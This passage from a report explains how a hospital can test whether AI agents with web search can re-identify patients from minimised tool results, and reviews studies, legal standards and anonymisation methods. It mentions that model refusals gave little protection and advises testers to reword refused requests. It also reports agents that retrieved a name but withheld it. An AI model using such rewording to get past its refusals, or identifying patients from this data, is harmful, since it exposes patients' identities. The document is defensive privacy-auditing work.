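This result differs from the 48 per cent on synthetic interviews for several reasons. The identifying facts in the synthetic interviews came from public web pages, so a search could find them, but a real interviewee may mention nothing that appears online. The test on real interviews also used a single small model and required its runs to agree, whereas the synthetic test accepted a correct name anywhere on a list. A stronger agent might well find more than 43 people. Some of the 43 could also be wrong, because an agent can make the same mistake in every run.

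Ko and colleagues got a similarly low count from ChatGPT conversations. A model chose 30 sessions that contained personal context from a set of 1,916, and the researchers masked names, email addresses and file paths. A Gemini agent received all 30 together, searched the web and identified one person. It narrowed the possibilities by place and employer, then by role and research topic, then by publications, and finally matched events in the chats to a public career history. The logs for this case came from the researchers' own group, with at most 12 possible users, so they could confirm the name. One user may have written several of the 30 conversations, so the result is not a rate of 1 in 30 people.

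By far the largest test produced the lowest rate. EU law requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymised search data with competing search engines. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tried to find the searches of 98,501 named people in a sample of that data. They chose people who had taken part in events such as conferences and races, and built profiles of them from public sources. Google's staff checked every suspected match. The team found 0.094 per cent of these people, or about 93, which was below the 0.47 per cent limit it had set in advance for an insignificant risk. In one region, the rate was above that limit.

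Unlike most of the other tests, this one began with a name and looked for a record. Many of the targets may have had no searches in the sample, so they would have been impossible to find. The low rate still matters to anyone who releases data, because it measures how much an attacker gains from a large, untargeted effort. It is less reassuring for a patient whose colleague already knows she is in the registry.

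### What an attempt costs

Li spent less than 50 cents and about four minutes on each interview. Lermen and colleagues paid between one and four dollars for each Hacker News profile, or roughly $1.50 to $6 for each person their agent named correctly. Neither figure includes the researchers' time. d'Entremont and colleagues counted working time and arrived at three hours and €105 for each verified match, excluding fees for Google's Gemini model. They considered even that too cheap to deter an attacker.

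*Anonymous in Name Only* (2026), a critical review of the same EU measures, reports a much cheaper exercise, with experiments on country-level data that cost less than $50 in total. It used search queries to find people in public records, including one query in which the user had typed his full name. Such queries contain direct identifiers that the anonymisation missed, so they are easier to trace than a record with only an age band and a district.

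Auxiliary data used to account for much of the expense of re-identification, because someone had to find and read the public sources. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how language-model agents can now compile detailed profiles of individuals automatically. These studies report prices at single points in time and don't measure a trend, but Lermen and colleagues expect the cost to keep falling. They also found that models' refusals gave little protection.

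When each attempt costs only a few dollars, everybody in a dataset is at risk, not only people of particular interest, because an attacker can try every record and keep the few confident answers. At four dollars a record and a success rate of 3.4 per cent, trying 1,000 records would cost $4,000 and yield 34 names.

### Which tests resemble a set of minimised tools

None of these experiments gave an agent several tools that each returned one minimised fact about the same person, though some came closer to this setup than others.

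| Test | What the agent started with | Closest situation at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| InferLink tables (Ko and colleagues) | Two small tables, shown in stages during a conversation | A session with two internal tools, one of which returns identities |
| Netflix ratings (Ko and colleagues) | A few inexact facts and a file of 1,000 records | A colleague who knows a little about a patient and can query the registry |
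| ChatGPT logs (Ko and colleagues) | 30 masked conversations, supplied together | An assistant that keeps its history from many sessions |
| Interviews (Li; Wen and Li) | A complete transcript and web search | A published set of patient interviews, or a tool that returns long notes |
| Forum accounts (Lermen and colleagues) | A summary of someone's posts and web search | A long free-text history |
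| Google searches (d'Entremont and colleagues) | Profiles of named people and a set of anonymised searches | A dataset that the hospital shares with another organisation |

The interview and forum tests resemble an attack on a published dataset, because the agent has the whole de-identified text from the start and makes tool calls only to search for auxiliary data. In AgentDoxx, that text includes about 800 words from the interviewee. The bed planner's four results total fewer than a dozen words, which gives the agent much less to search for. The high success rates in the interview and forum tests are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent could identify a patient from the four fields alone. They become relevant if the hospital adds a tool that returns clinical notes, which can easily run to 800 words about one person.

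InferLink comes closest to a session with several tools, because the agent receives structured data in stages and has to combine it to do its job. Suppose the hospital adds a fifth tool for booking patient transport, which returns passengers' names, districts and travel dates. The bed planner asks whether transport delays are causing long stays. To answer, the agent would have to compare the transport list with the admission records, and could attach a name to a diagnosis without searching the web or being asked to identify a patient.

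## Testing a set of tools and setting the pass mark

No published re-identification rate describes the hospital's own tools, so the hospital has to measure that rate itself. The test needs people whose identities the tester already knows, an agent that tries to identify them, and a pass mark written down before anyone sees a result.

### Preparing the test

A successful test identifies somebody, so the tester needs permission before starting. This means written approval from whoever is responsible for the data, a review by an ethics committee, and confirmation that the model provider's terms allow the experiment. The plan should specify who may see the names the agent produces and when the tester will delete them, and it should forbid contacting anyone to confirm a match. People the agent names wrongly also need protection, because a wrong guess can link them to someone else's diagnosis.

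Invented patients are the safest targets. The tester can draw their ages, districts, admission weeks and diagnoses from the registry's overall patterns, which keeps the matching counts realistic without copying a real patient. Invented patients have left no traces on the web for an agent to find, so the tester also has to invent the auxiliary data, such as news stories and staff pages, and put it in a closed collection that stands in for the web. Some patients should have no page, so that the tester can measure how often the agent names a stranger when it should give up.

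With consenting volunteers, a tester can use the real web, including its irrelevant and missing information. Volunteers may be easier to find than the average patient, as people who link a forum account to their CV probably are, so a careful tester would use both groups and report their results separately.

Notes written for invented patients need particular care, because a word that is nearly harmless in one note can identify the patient in another. When Wen and Li prepared their interviews, for example, reviewers removed a company's name if the speaker had founded the company, but could leave it in if the speaker only worked there.

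### Running it

The test should use the strongest agent available at the time, even if the hospital's own assistant uses a weaker model, because the hospital can't control which model someone uses on tool results they have copied elsewhere. At least one of the models used should be open-weight, because no provider can monitor or withdraw it.

Results are comparable only if every agent has the same tools and the same number of calls. Wen and Li gave all their searching agents the same search service and the same limits. An agent that used up its searches received a message telling it to answer from what it had. A low limit understates what a patient attacker could do, so it is worth also testing part of the sample with a much higher limit.

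The tester should then run two kinds of session for each target. In an ordinary session, the tester asks for what the bed planner would ask for, to test whether the agent tends to identify the patient unprompted. In an explicit session, the tester asks who the patient is, to test whether the agent can identify them. In the InferLink tests, these results differed widely between models. An agent given an ordinary request may work out who the patient is without saying so. To check, the tester can switch off the tools after scoring the session and ask whom the records describe. If the agent refuses an explicit request, the tester should reword it and try again, because an attacker would.

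A simple matching program should attempt the same targets as the agent. After each tool result, it removes everyone who doesn't fit from a list of named people, and it gives a name if exactly one person is left. If it does as well as the agent, the fields themselves identify patients and no instruction to the agent will help. Language models don't always improve on simple matching. In *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026) linked 97.3 per cent of a set of anonymised court records to the right case by comparing words, but only 71.5 per cent when a language model first picked out clues to search with.

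Every run ends in a correct name, a wrong name or no name. Wen and Li divide the runs with no name into those that describe a person without naming anyone and those that make no attempt to identify anyone. The distinction matters at a hospital, where "a Harbour teacher who collapsed at a school concert" would be enough for any colleague to identify the person.

The tester should also record whether the right name appeared in the search results, whatever the agent then wrote. When Wen and Li instructed agents to respect privacy, accuracy fell from 75.1 to 21.6 per cent. Yet in 37 per cent of the responses that withheld the name, the agent had already retrieved it, and a tester who scored only the final answer would have counted those runs as safe.

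### What the tools add to what the model knew

A model may identify a well-known volunteer from its training data, and the request itself may contain clues to who a volunteer is. Running the test for each volunteer under four conditions separates the effect of these sources from the effect of the tools.

| Hospital's tools | Web search | What a correct name would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | The request and the model's training |
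| Off | On | The request, training and the web |
| On | Off | The tool results and training |
| On | On | Everything together |

For an agent with web access, the risk that the hospital's tools add is the difference between the fourth row and the second. Invented patients can't appear in the model's training data, so if the agent names one correctly, the name must have come from the test materials or a lucky guess.

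The comparison should be made person by person. Suppose the agent names 12 of 100 volunteers when it has both the hospital's tools and the web, and 4 when it has only the web. Three people are in both groups, so nine were named only with the hospital's tools and one only without them. If the tools made no difference, each of those ten people would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split at least as uneven as nine to one would happen about 2 per cent of the time. The tools probably add risk, and the best estimate of the increase is 8 percentage points.

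Counting only confident answers can distort a comparison between runs with and without a tool. In Wen and Li's study, DeepSeek-V4 Flash labelled a larger share of its guesses as confident when it had no web search, and the accuracy of those it rated "very high" fell from 99 to 55 per cent. Kimi K3 labelled a smaller share as confident, and those guesses stayed accurate. The tester should therefore check how well a model's confidence labels predict accuracy under each condition before using them as a filter.

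### How many trials are enough

Suppose the agent names nobody in 100 trials. If its true success rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)<sup>100</sup>. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup> ≈ 2.95%

The tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 3 per cent, because a higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95 per cent of the time. In a registry of 200,000 people, up to 5,900 patients could still be identifiable. For n trials with no successes, the upper limit on the rate is approximately 3/n.

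| Rate the hospital wants to rule out | Trials needed, with no success |
|---|---|
| 9% | 32 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.47% (the limit d'Entremont and colleagues set for Google's search data) | 636 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Each correct name quickly raises the upper limit on the true re-identification rate. One correct name in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7 per cent, and four are compatible with a rate of up to 8.9 per cent.

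These calculations assume that each trial uses a different person drawn at random, so testing ten patients ten times each still gives a sample of only ten. Repeated runs on the same patient measure how much an agent gains by trying again. If the runs are independent, an agent with a 10 per cent chance of naming a particular patient in one run has a 65 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten.

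Random samples also tend to miss the people most at risk. If 2 per cent of patients are easy to identify, a sample of 100 has a 13 per cent chance of including none of them. The tester should add a separate group of hard cases, such as patients over 90, people with rare diagnoses and residents of small districts. This group needs enough trials of its own, because ten trials on patients over 90 with no re-identifications are still consistent with a true re-identification rate of 26 per cent among them.

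### Conformal Privacy Auditing

A success rate counts only the names an agent gets right. If an agent narrows 200,000 people to three and then picks the wrong one, the attempt counts as a failure, though the patient has lost most of her protection. Conformal Privacy Auditing, which Huang and colleagues introduced in September 2026, measures how far an agent narrows the candidates. For each document, it produces a shortlist that contains the correct person with a probability the tester chooses, such as 95 per cent.

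The method needs an attacker that can spread its belief over a fixed list of candidates. If the model doesn't reveal its probabilities, the tester can make it choose from the list many times and count how often it picks each person. The tester then calibrates the attacker on documents whose subjects are known:

1. For each of n calibration documents, rank the candidates by probability. Add up the probabilities of the true person and of everyone ranked at least as high. This sum is the document's score, and a low score means the attacker was close to the truth.
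2. Sort the n scores and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the accepted chance of a miss and the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 documents and α = 0.05, it is the 96th lowest.
3. For a new document, calculate the same sum for every candidate, and keep those whose sum is no higher than that threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and the attacker gives five candidates probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The running totals are 0.50, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00. The first three candidates go on the shortlist because their totals are below 0.90.

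If the new document is the same kind of thing as the calibration documents, its true score is equally likely to take any rank among the 101 scores. The chance that it is one of the lowest 96 is therefore at least 96/101, or just over 95 per cent. This guarantee holds however bad the attacker's probabilities are, although worse probabilities make the shortlists longer.

Huang and colleagues tried this on 1,268 court records, varying what the attacker knew about each case.

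| Attacker's information about the cases | First guess right | Median shortlist at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 5.2% | 1,268 |
| Keywords | 97.3% | 1 |
| Keywords, with quasi-identifiers masked in the released records | 87.2% | 4 |

The same records went from fully hidden to fully exposed once the attacker had keywords. The result also depends heavily on the chosen probability. For the masked records, the median shortlist length was 19 at 99 per cent, 4 at 95 per cent and 1 at 90 per cent.

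The guarantee depends on two assumptions that an agent can easily break. The first is that nothing changes between calibration and use. When Huang and colleagues calibrated an attacker with ten known blog posts per author and then used it with only one, the shortlists contained the true author 83.5 per cent of the time instead of 95. The second assumption is that the true person is on the candidate list. If a share ρ of the true people are missing from the list, the guarantee falls to (1 − ρ)(1 − α). In one test that kept only the 50 likeliest candidates, 16 per cent of the true people were missing and the shortlists contained the right person 84 per cent of the time. A hospital that shortens its candidate list of 200,000 to save money would have the same problem.

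A long shortlist can also be falsely reassuring. With descriptions of famous people, the attacker's first guess was right 47 per cent of the time, yet the median shortlist had 120 names. Shortlists have to be long enough to catch the hardest cases, which makes them longer for easy ones too. Huang and colleagues suggest withholding documents whose shortlist is below some minimum size, and compare this with official limits on re-identification risk. They also warn that one divided by the length of the shortlist is not a probability of re-identification, as the results for famous people illustrate. A rule that released any document with more than 11 names on its shortlist could release many that the attacker identifies on the first guess. The 95 per cent is also an average over documents, so the misses could all involve one kind of patient.

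The experiments provide little evidence about agents. Most of the attackers compared words, using clues from small language models. GPT-5's clues produced the same published figures as plain word-matching in both groups of people where it was tried. For the hospital, the "document" would be all the results from one session, and the attacker would be an agent that chose its own calls. The mathematics allows that, but the calibration would have to be redone.

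### Means "reasonably likely" to be used

The hospital still needs to know what result is good enough, and the law only partly settles this. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, information is personal data if somebody could identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, time and available technology. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) reproduces a recital, proposed by the European Commission, that restates how the EU's Court of Justice interprets this test. Means are not reasonably likely to be used if the risk of identification is insignificant in reality, because the law prohibits identification or because it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour.

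The Court refined the test on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The EDPS, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, objected that the Board hadn't told people about Deloitte. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*, the Court held that the status of such data depends on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people. The same comments could be personal data for the Board but not for Deloitte. However, the Court judged the duty to inform people from the Board's position at the time the comments were collected.

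The Commission then proposed to write this relative test into the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus package. EDRi's *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) reports that a compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, deleted the proposed definition. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports the same of a version dated 21 May. The law firm SKW Schwarz described the talks as still under way in July 2026. At that point the GDPR's definition was unchanged, and the Court's reading of it still applied.

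The hospital holds the registry and can look its patients up, so the tool results are personal data in its hands even if an agent fails to re-identify anyone 3,000 times in a row. A good test result is evidence that the hospital protects the data well, but the GDPR still applies to the planning assistant.

The result matters more for outsiders that use the data for their own purposes, such as a search provider. Agents make it harder to claim that identifying people would take these outsiders disproportionate effort, since published attempts cost a few dollars each, although a low price doesn't mean an attempt will succeed. A legal ban on re-identification also counts in the provider's favour, but it can't prevent accidental linking.

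### The IQVIA decision

In September 2026 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ruled on a database of coded patient records without names. The database belonged to IQVIA Solutions Italy, part of a group that analyses health data. According to *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026), the company paid for an add-on to family doctors' software that extracted their patients' records and sent them to IQVIA. The doctors got the software free, and about 800 of them supplied records on roughly a million people.

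The Garante fined IQVIA €7 million after rejecting its claim that the data were anonymous. According to the EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, the main reason was that each patient had a permanent code, which let anyone with the data follow a person over time. Combined with year of birth, sex, location, diagnoses, prescriptions and other details, the code made it possible to single patients out with reasonably available means. The hospital's stay code also links a patient's records, but only within one stay.

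Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, recounts that IQVIA had two assessments rating the re-identification risk as low, one of which used k-anonymity. The Garante replied that k-anonymity covers only some attributes and can leave people exposed through the rest. It also held that the ability to re-identify people is enough, whether or not the company intended to use it. So a test that leaves out some fields, or assumes that nobody will try to re-identify people, would do little to persuade this regulator.

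The Garante asked whether anyone could single a person out, link their records to other data, or infer something new about them. If any of these is possible, the data are not anonymous. These criteria date from 2014, and PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) reports that the EDPB's draft guidelines would replace them and add an element on re-identification by inference. Under either version, a test that checks only whether the agent finds a name is too narrow, because it would miss a patient whom the agent singled out without finding her name.

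The *SRB* ruling didn't help IQVIA. The company called itself a technological, financial and operational partner in a project led by the doctors' professional society. The Garante found that IQVIA had chosen the add-on, paid for it, owned the database and used it for its own business. In Hennis's account, a company that designs the whole data flow can't claim to be a mere recipient. That claim would also fail for a software firm that designed the hospital's tools, ran them and kept the results for its own products.

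Free text caused the plainest failure. Doctors had typed names, tax codes and addresses into their notes, and the add-on didn't remove them. The database directly identified about 3,370 patients, with health data for about 3,080, so finding them required neither an agent nor a linkage attack.

IQVIA has 120 days to comply if it wants to keep using the data. Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026) reports that the company reserves the right to appeal. A French subsidiary had already received a €5 million fine in May, mainly for not respecting the safeguards on two health databases. Ravia and Hammer (2026) note in *CNIL Fines IQVIA EUR 5 Million Over Health Data* that the subsidiary, too, had cited *SRB*.

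### British, American and Canadian tests

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office asks whether a "motivated intruder" would succeed in identifying someone. This intruder is reasonably competent, starts without prior knowledge, and can ask questions and use the internet, libraries and public records, but has no specialist skills such as hacking and doesn't break the law. An organisation can run the test by appointing someone to try. But an agent gives ordinary people access to specialist methods, so a trial without one now underestimates what an intruder can do. Because the intruder starts without prior knowledge, the test also leaves out the hospital's most likely attacker, a colleague who already knows a good deal. That case needs a separate session in which the tester gives the agent what a colleague would know.

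The US health privacy law, HIPAA, offers two ways to de-identify data. One is to remove 18 listed kinds of identifier. The hospital's tools would fail this test, because the list includes admission dates more precise than a year and most areas smaller than a state. The other is expert determination, in which someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find and document that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a person from the data together with other reasonably available information. The government's guidance sets no number for "very small". An expert who knows that the recipient will be an agent with web search has to take that into account.

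Huang and colleagues cite a threshold of 0.09 from the Ontario privacy commissioner's 2016 guidelines on structured data. That is roughly one in eleven, so a patient needs about ten others who look the same in the data. On the earlier hospital figures, the session passes after three calls, when the chance that a match is correct is about 8 per cent, but fails after the fourth, when the agent asks for the diagnosis group and the chance rises to 69 per cent.

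| Test | Requirement | Effect of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after *SRB* | Insignificant risk from means reasonably likely to be used | Cuts the time, cost and labour that the test weighs |
| UK motivated intruder | A competent person without special skills fails | Gives that person special skills |
| HIPAA expert determination | "Very small" risk from an anticipated recipient | Widens what is reasonably available to the recipient |
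| Ontario | Risk of no more than 0.09 | Leaves the number alone, but adds inferred facts that raise the risk |

### Choosing the mark

A limit of 0.09 makes sense as a ceiling for each patient, but it would be far too loose as an average naming rate, because 9 per cent of the registry is 18,000 people. The hospital therefore needs one pass mark for how far the results narrow down who a patient could be, and another for how often an agent produces a name.

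The hospital should first check how far the tools narrow the set of matching patients, because this takes less work than an agent test. It can replay typical sessions against the registry and count how many end with fewer than 11 matching patients. With the four current tools, most would. Until that is fixed, an agent test is worth running only if the hospital wants to know how urgent the repair is.

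For naming, a reasonable pass mark might be that the tools add less than 1 percentage point to the success rate, with 95 per cent confidence. If the agent names no one correctly, 299 random patients are enough to show this, because the added risk can't exceed the total. If it names one patient correctly, the hospital needs 473 patients in total, with no further success. The group of hard cases should have a stricter rule, such as no correct names. Wrong names need a limit as well, and the hospital might well decide that a false match in a medical record is as bad as a true one.

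The 1 per cent pass mark is a judgement about harm, and a psychiatric clinic could reasonably choose 0.1 per cent. The exact number matters less than fixing it before the test, as d'Entremont and colleagues did. A hospital that sees two correct names and only then decides that 3 per cent was acceptable has not tested its tools. A hospital that adjusts its tools until the agent stops finding the same 300 people has not tested them either, so the tester needs a new set of people after a repair.

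### Repeating the test

The hospital should repeat the test when it changes models, because newer models named far more of Wen and Li's interviewees than an older one did. A provider may also update a hosted model without changing its name, so the hospital should use a fixed version where the provider allows it.

The hospital should repeat the test when it adds a tool or a field, raises the number of calls, rewrites the agent's instructions or starts keeping conversations between sessions. It should also retest when it moves from the full registry to one clinic's patients, even if the tools stay the same, because fewer people will match each result. A new outside source, such as a leaked customer list covering the same town, is another reason to retest.

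Models and data outside the hospital also change, even when nothing inside it does. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026) recommends periodic reassessment for this reason, and some American experts put an expiry date on their HIPAA determinations. A full test is expensive, but the hospital can keep a few dozen patients whom the agent nearly named and test each major new model on them. If the agent starts naming them, the old result is no longer valid.

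## Reducing what each call returns

If a set of tools fails the test, the most direct fix is for the tools to return less. For structured fields, the hospital can calculate the effect before changing anything. Together, the bed planner's four results match an expected 0.8 other people. Replacing the admission week with the month would raise that to about 3.5, still well short of the ten or so that the Ontario limit implies. Dropping the admission date would raise it to about 42, but the assistant could then no longer tell how far the stay has overrun.

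Such a calculation is not possible for free text. A designer can edit the text and test whether an agent can still identify the person, replace the text with a computed answer, or leave it unchanged and instruct the model to be discreet.

### Masking, redaction and false values

Wen and Li edited 143 of their synthetic interviews in five ways and gave every version to 12 agent configurations, 11 of which could search the web. Each of these interviews had already been solved by at least one configuration, so the scores start high.

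| Change to the text | Characters changed | Average accuracy | Best attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking named entities | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Paraphrasing learned passages | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Redacting learned passages | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Inserting false attribute values | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

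Named-entity masking, the usual way to clean text before a large release, uses software (here Microsoft's Presidio) to find and blank out the names of people, places and organisations. It gave little protection here because the interviewees could be identified from ordinary phrases, such as a job described alongside a project and the years it took. Wen and Li report that at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3 per cent of the masked transcripts. Kimi K3 alone scored 85.3 per cent, so the figure for all 12 attackers together may well be higher.

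To learn which passages to redact, Wen and Li had a model read each transcript alongside the agents' search queries, search results and any visible reasoning from earlier attacks, and mark the passages that had helped to identify the person. They then trained a small open-weight model to mark such passages from the transcript alone. The smaller model found only about half of the passages the first had marked, but redacting its selections reduced the agents' average accuracy far more than masking did. Paraphrasing the same passages worked less well, presumably because an agent can still search for a reworded fact.

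Having a model replace details such as a speciality or a location with plausible false ones gave the lowest average. In 44 of the 143 transcripts, no attacker could identify the person. But Wen and Li helped the model by giving it a list of facts from the interviewee's own web pages, which a hospital does not have for its patients. Some of the stronger attackers noticed that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, dismissed them as transcription errors and still named the right person.

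False values are a poor choice for a planning assistant because a wrong age or diagnosis could send a patient to the wrong ward, and a false description may fit another real patient. False values suit published research text better, as long as readers know the text contains them.

### AURA

Redaction protects people by deleting information that somebody may need. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tried to keep more of it with a method called AURA, which works in four steps:

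1. A model with web search reads the transcript and lists the kinds of detail that could lead to this particular person. AURA adds them to eight standard attributes, such as age, location and occupation.
2. A model infers as many of these details as it can and rewrites the text to hide them. It repeats this until it can infer nothing more or reaches a fixed number of rounds.
3. AURA compares the rewritten text with the original. Each passage that changed becomes a blank, and everything else stays word for word.
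4. A model writes several sets of replacements for the blanks. AURA rules out versions that remain too specific, then picks the one that reveals least. It considers lost information only to break a tie.

The test used 53 of Anthropic's real interviews, all of which an agent had previously traced to a person or a small group. Three web-searching agents attacked each edited version. To measure usefulness, the researchers compiled 4,758 pairs, each linking a fact about an interviewee's background to something the person had said, and checked how many a reader could still recover.

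| Method | Re-identified, out of 53 (lowest to highest of three attackers) | Pairs still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio masking | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier anonymiser, eight fixed attributes | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight fixed attributes | 3–14 | 72.7–74.7% |
| AURA, with details specific to each transcript | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

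AURA's first step seems to matter most for privacy. When AURA and the earlier anonymiser used the same model and the same eight attributes, agents re-identified about 11 people on average after either method. Adding details specific to each transcript to those eight attributes reduced the count to seven or fewer. The later steps mainly preserve information, because AURA rewrites only the blanks.

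A single rewrite was less safe with detailed instructions than with brief ones. The detailed instructions specified what to preserve as well as what to change, and the model probably kept details that an agent could search for. Li and colleagues also tested a method that substitutes words at random. At its strictest setting, it prevented every re-identification but preserved none of the pairs.

AURA has no formal guarantee. With a sample of only 53 interviews, seven successes are compatible with a true rate between about 6 and 25 per cent. The interviews were also unusually hard to protect, because an agent had already traced every one.

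### Why clinical letters gave a better result

A study of medical text, *The Text Beside the Image*, is much more reassuring than these results. Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) ran 13 detectors over 400 German discharge letters and replaced anything that at least one of them flagged as an identifier. Together, the detectors missed one of 2,800 mentions of people. In a blog post of the same name, Maier (2026) concludes that pseudonymising clinical text "has become very safe" if the set of detectors is large enough.

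The protection made the letters only slightly less useful. The detectors also altered about 13 per cent of the words that were not identifiers, but with all 15 in use, a program that extracts medications still scored 0.346 on the edited letters, compared with 0.371 on the originals. The effect on other clinical tasks may be even smaller. *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (Bao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing or redacting identifiers changed the accuracy of diagnosis coding by at most one percentage point.

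Unlike Wen and Li, Maier and colleagues tested whether an attacker could recover the names that the detectors had replaced. One attack compared how often each replacement name appeared with how common real names are. Another used similar wording to try to link letters about the same person. In a third, a language model chose from a list of ten names. None of the attackers searched the web for facts in the letters.

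The researchers inserted invented names into letters that already lacked names, so a web search would have found nobody. The letters kept their dates, which the researchers left out of the scoring. At the hospital, an admission date is among the most identifying facts a tool can return.

Even before the detectors changed anything, the attempt to link letters put the right person first in only 2.73 per cent of attempts, partly because more than half the patients appeared in just one letter and discharge letters all use much the same words. Maier and colleagues say the near-zero rate after replacement is due more to this collection of letters than to the protection. Their results on e-mails are stronger evidence, since the same attack succeeded in 72 per cent of attempts on the originals and 0.9 per cent after replacement. An attacker trained on labelled examples reached 3.9 per cent.

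When the researchers replaced a word in the e-mails only if two detectors agreed on it, the number of names left visible rose from 152 to 1,816, and successful links rose fivefold. Maier therefore advises spending money on finding more identifiers rather than on cleverer replacements.

That advice is sound for names, but it would not have protected Wen and Li's interviewees. Presidio changed so little of their text because it contained few names. A better name detector would still leave the description of the job and the project untouched. The hospital should run several detectors over its notes, because the IQVIA case shows what happens when names are left in doctors' notes. It should then assume that all of them have missed a sentence about a teacher who collapsed at a school concert.

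The detectors' output can contain either a realistic false name or a label such as "person" in place of a real name. A model can sometimes work out from memory whose name a label replaced. On public court judgments, a language model chose the right name from ten options 34 per cent of the time when the text had labels and 11 per cent when it had false names. Guessing would give 10 per cent. An attacker who recognises the false names can remove this advantage by replacing them with labels. A false name that stays the same from letter to letter also links those letters, just as the stay code links a patient's results.

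### Returning an answer instead of the record

The bed planner only needs to know whether the patient's stay has overrun, and a program can work that out without showing the model the arrival date. In *AskWearables*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a system on this principle for data from fitness watches and similar devices.

An agent sends AskWearables a question in plain language, such as how many steps the user took last week. A second language model, the planner, turns the question into a structured query that specifies a measurement, a period and one of eight operations, such as an average or a trend. The planner has access to the question and a catalogue of available measurements, but never to the stored record. Ordinary tested code then runs the query, and the agent receives a short result with warnings about any missing data.

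Before the code reads any data, a policy check compares the query with a grant, which is the user's permission to one agent for one purpose. The check refuses measurements outside the grant, shortens the period if necessary, and requires separate permission for sensitive categories such as blood glucose. The purpose is fixed when the user gives consent, so an agent can't obtain more data by claiming a different purpose. The check can also cap the number of results per day, though the study didn't use the cap. It records every release and refusal.

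The check also chooses how much detail to release. It normally picks the lowest of four levels that can answer the question.

| Level | What the agent receives | A hospital equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Whether a condition is met | The stay has overrun |
| Bucket | A direction and a rough size | The stay has overrun by a lot |
| Values | Figures with units | The stay has overrun by nine days |
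| Raw | Individual readings and free text | The admission date and the ward notes |

If the grant doesn't allow the level a question needs, AskWearables gives a coarser answer instead of refusing, because a refusal would encourage the agent to rephrase and try again.

Kodathala and colleagues compared AskWearables with two common designs, using nine models and 100 questions about ten invented people. One design put the person's whole 45-day record into the model's input, and the other gave the model unrestricted tools for fetching data.

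| | Whole record | Unrestricted tools | AskWearables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 83% | 82% | 97% |
| Typical amount of data delivered, in characters | 11,630 | 666 | 934 |
| Privacy tests with a leak | 55.0% | 23.7% | 0.3% |

Minimising the data made the answers more accurate here, mostly because weaker models are bad at arithmetic over long tables. Accuracy was 14 points higher than with the whole record, or about 7 points higher after excluding the runs that hit an output limit and one question whose marking scheme resembled AskWearables' own rule. The unrestricted tools delivered even less data than AskWearables did, but an agent could have used them to fetch anything else just as easily.

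In one privacy test, a scheduling assistant had to ask the user's manager to move a meeting and give the user's sleep data as the reason. When the assistant had the whole record or unrestricted tools, its message often quoted hours of sleep. AskWearables gave it only a broad category instead. The only leak in 300 runs with AskWearables was a message that mentioned "about 5 hours", a figure the model had made up.

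The low leak rate was almost guaranteed, because the grant in each test withheld every figure that counted as a leak. The result confirms that the policy check works, but it shows little about what an agent could infer from the coarse answers. Kodathala and colleagues didn't test re-identification, and they acknowledge that a bucket can still be a clue to an illness. The three most capable models leaked at most once in 20 runs under any design, so most of the difference comes from weaker models.

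On a public benchmark of questions about health data, AskWearables was right on 50 per cent of the questions it should have been able to answer, compared with 56 per cent for models that had the whole record. Some of the strongest models lost the most accuracy, with GPT-6.2 Astra falling from 65 to 45 per cent. AskWearables also had no operation for more than half of the benchmark's 4,000 questions, such as those about medians. It was better at turning down questions outside its range, correctly refusing 84 per cent of them, compared with 48 per cent with the whole record.

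Excessive minimisation was the largest single cause of wrong answers. When asked on how many days a user had slept less than six hours, AskWearables returned only a yes or no, because its rule set the level of detail by the type of operation, regardless of the question's wording. After Kodathala and colleagues changed the rule, they tested the revised system on new questions. It matched the whole-record design at 55 per cent when they marked the answers by the questions' wording, but trailed it by 40 to 47 per cent when they used the benchmark's own answer key.

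The hospital could apply the same idea by replacing its four tools with two. The first would flag an overrun. The second would use the patient's age, sex, district and diagnosis internally and return a shortlist of places that could take the patient. If 1 patient in 10 has an overrun and 1 in 100 would get the same shortlist, about 200 people in the registry would match both results. The four original results match fewer than two people, including the patient.

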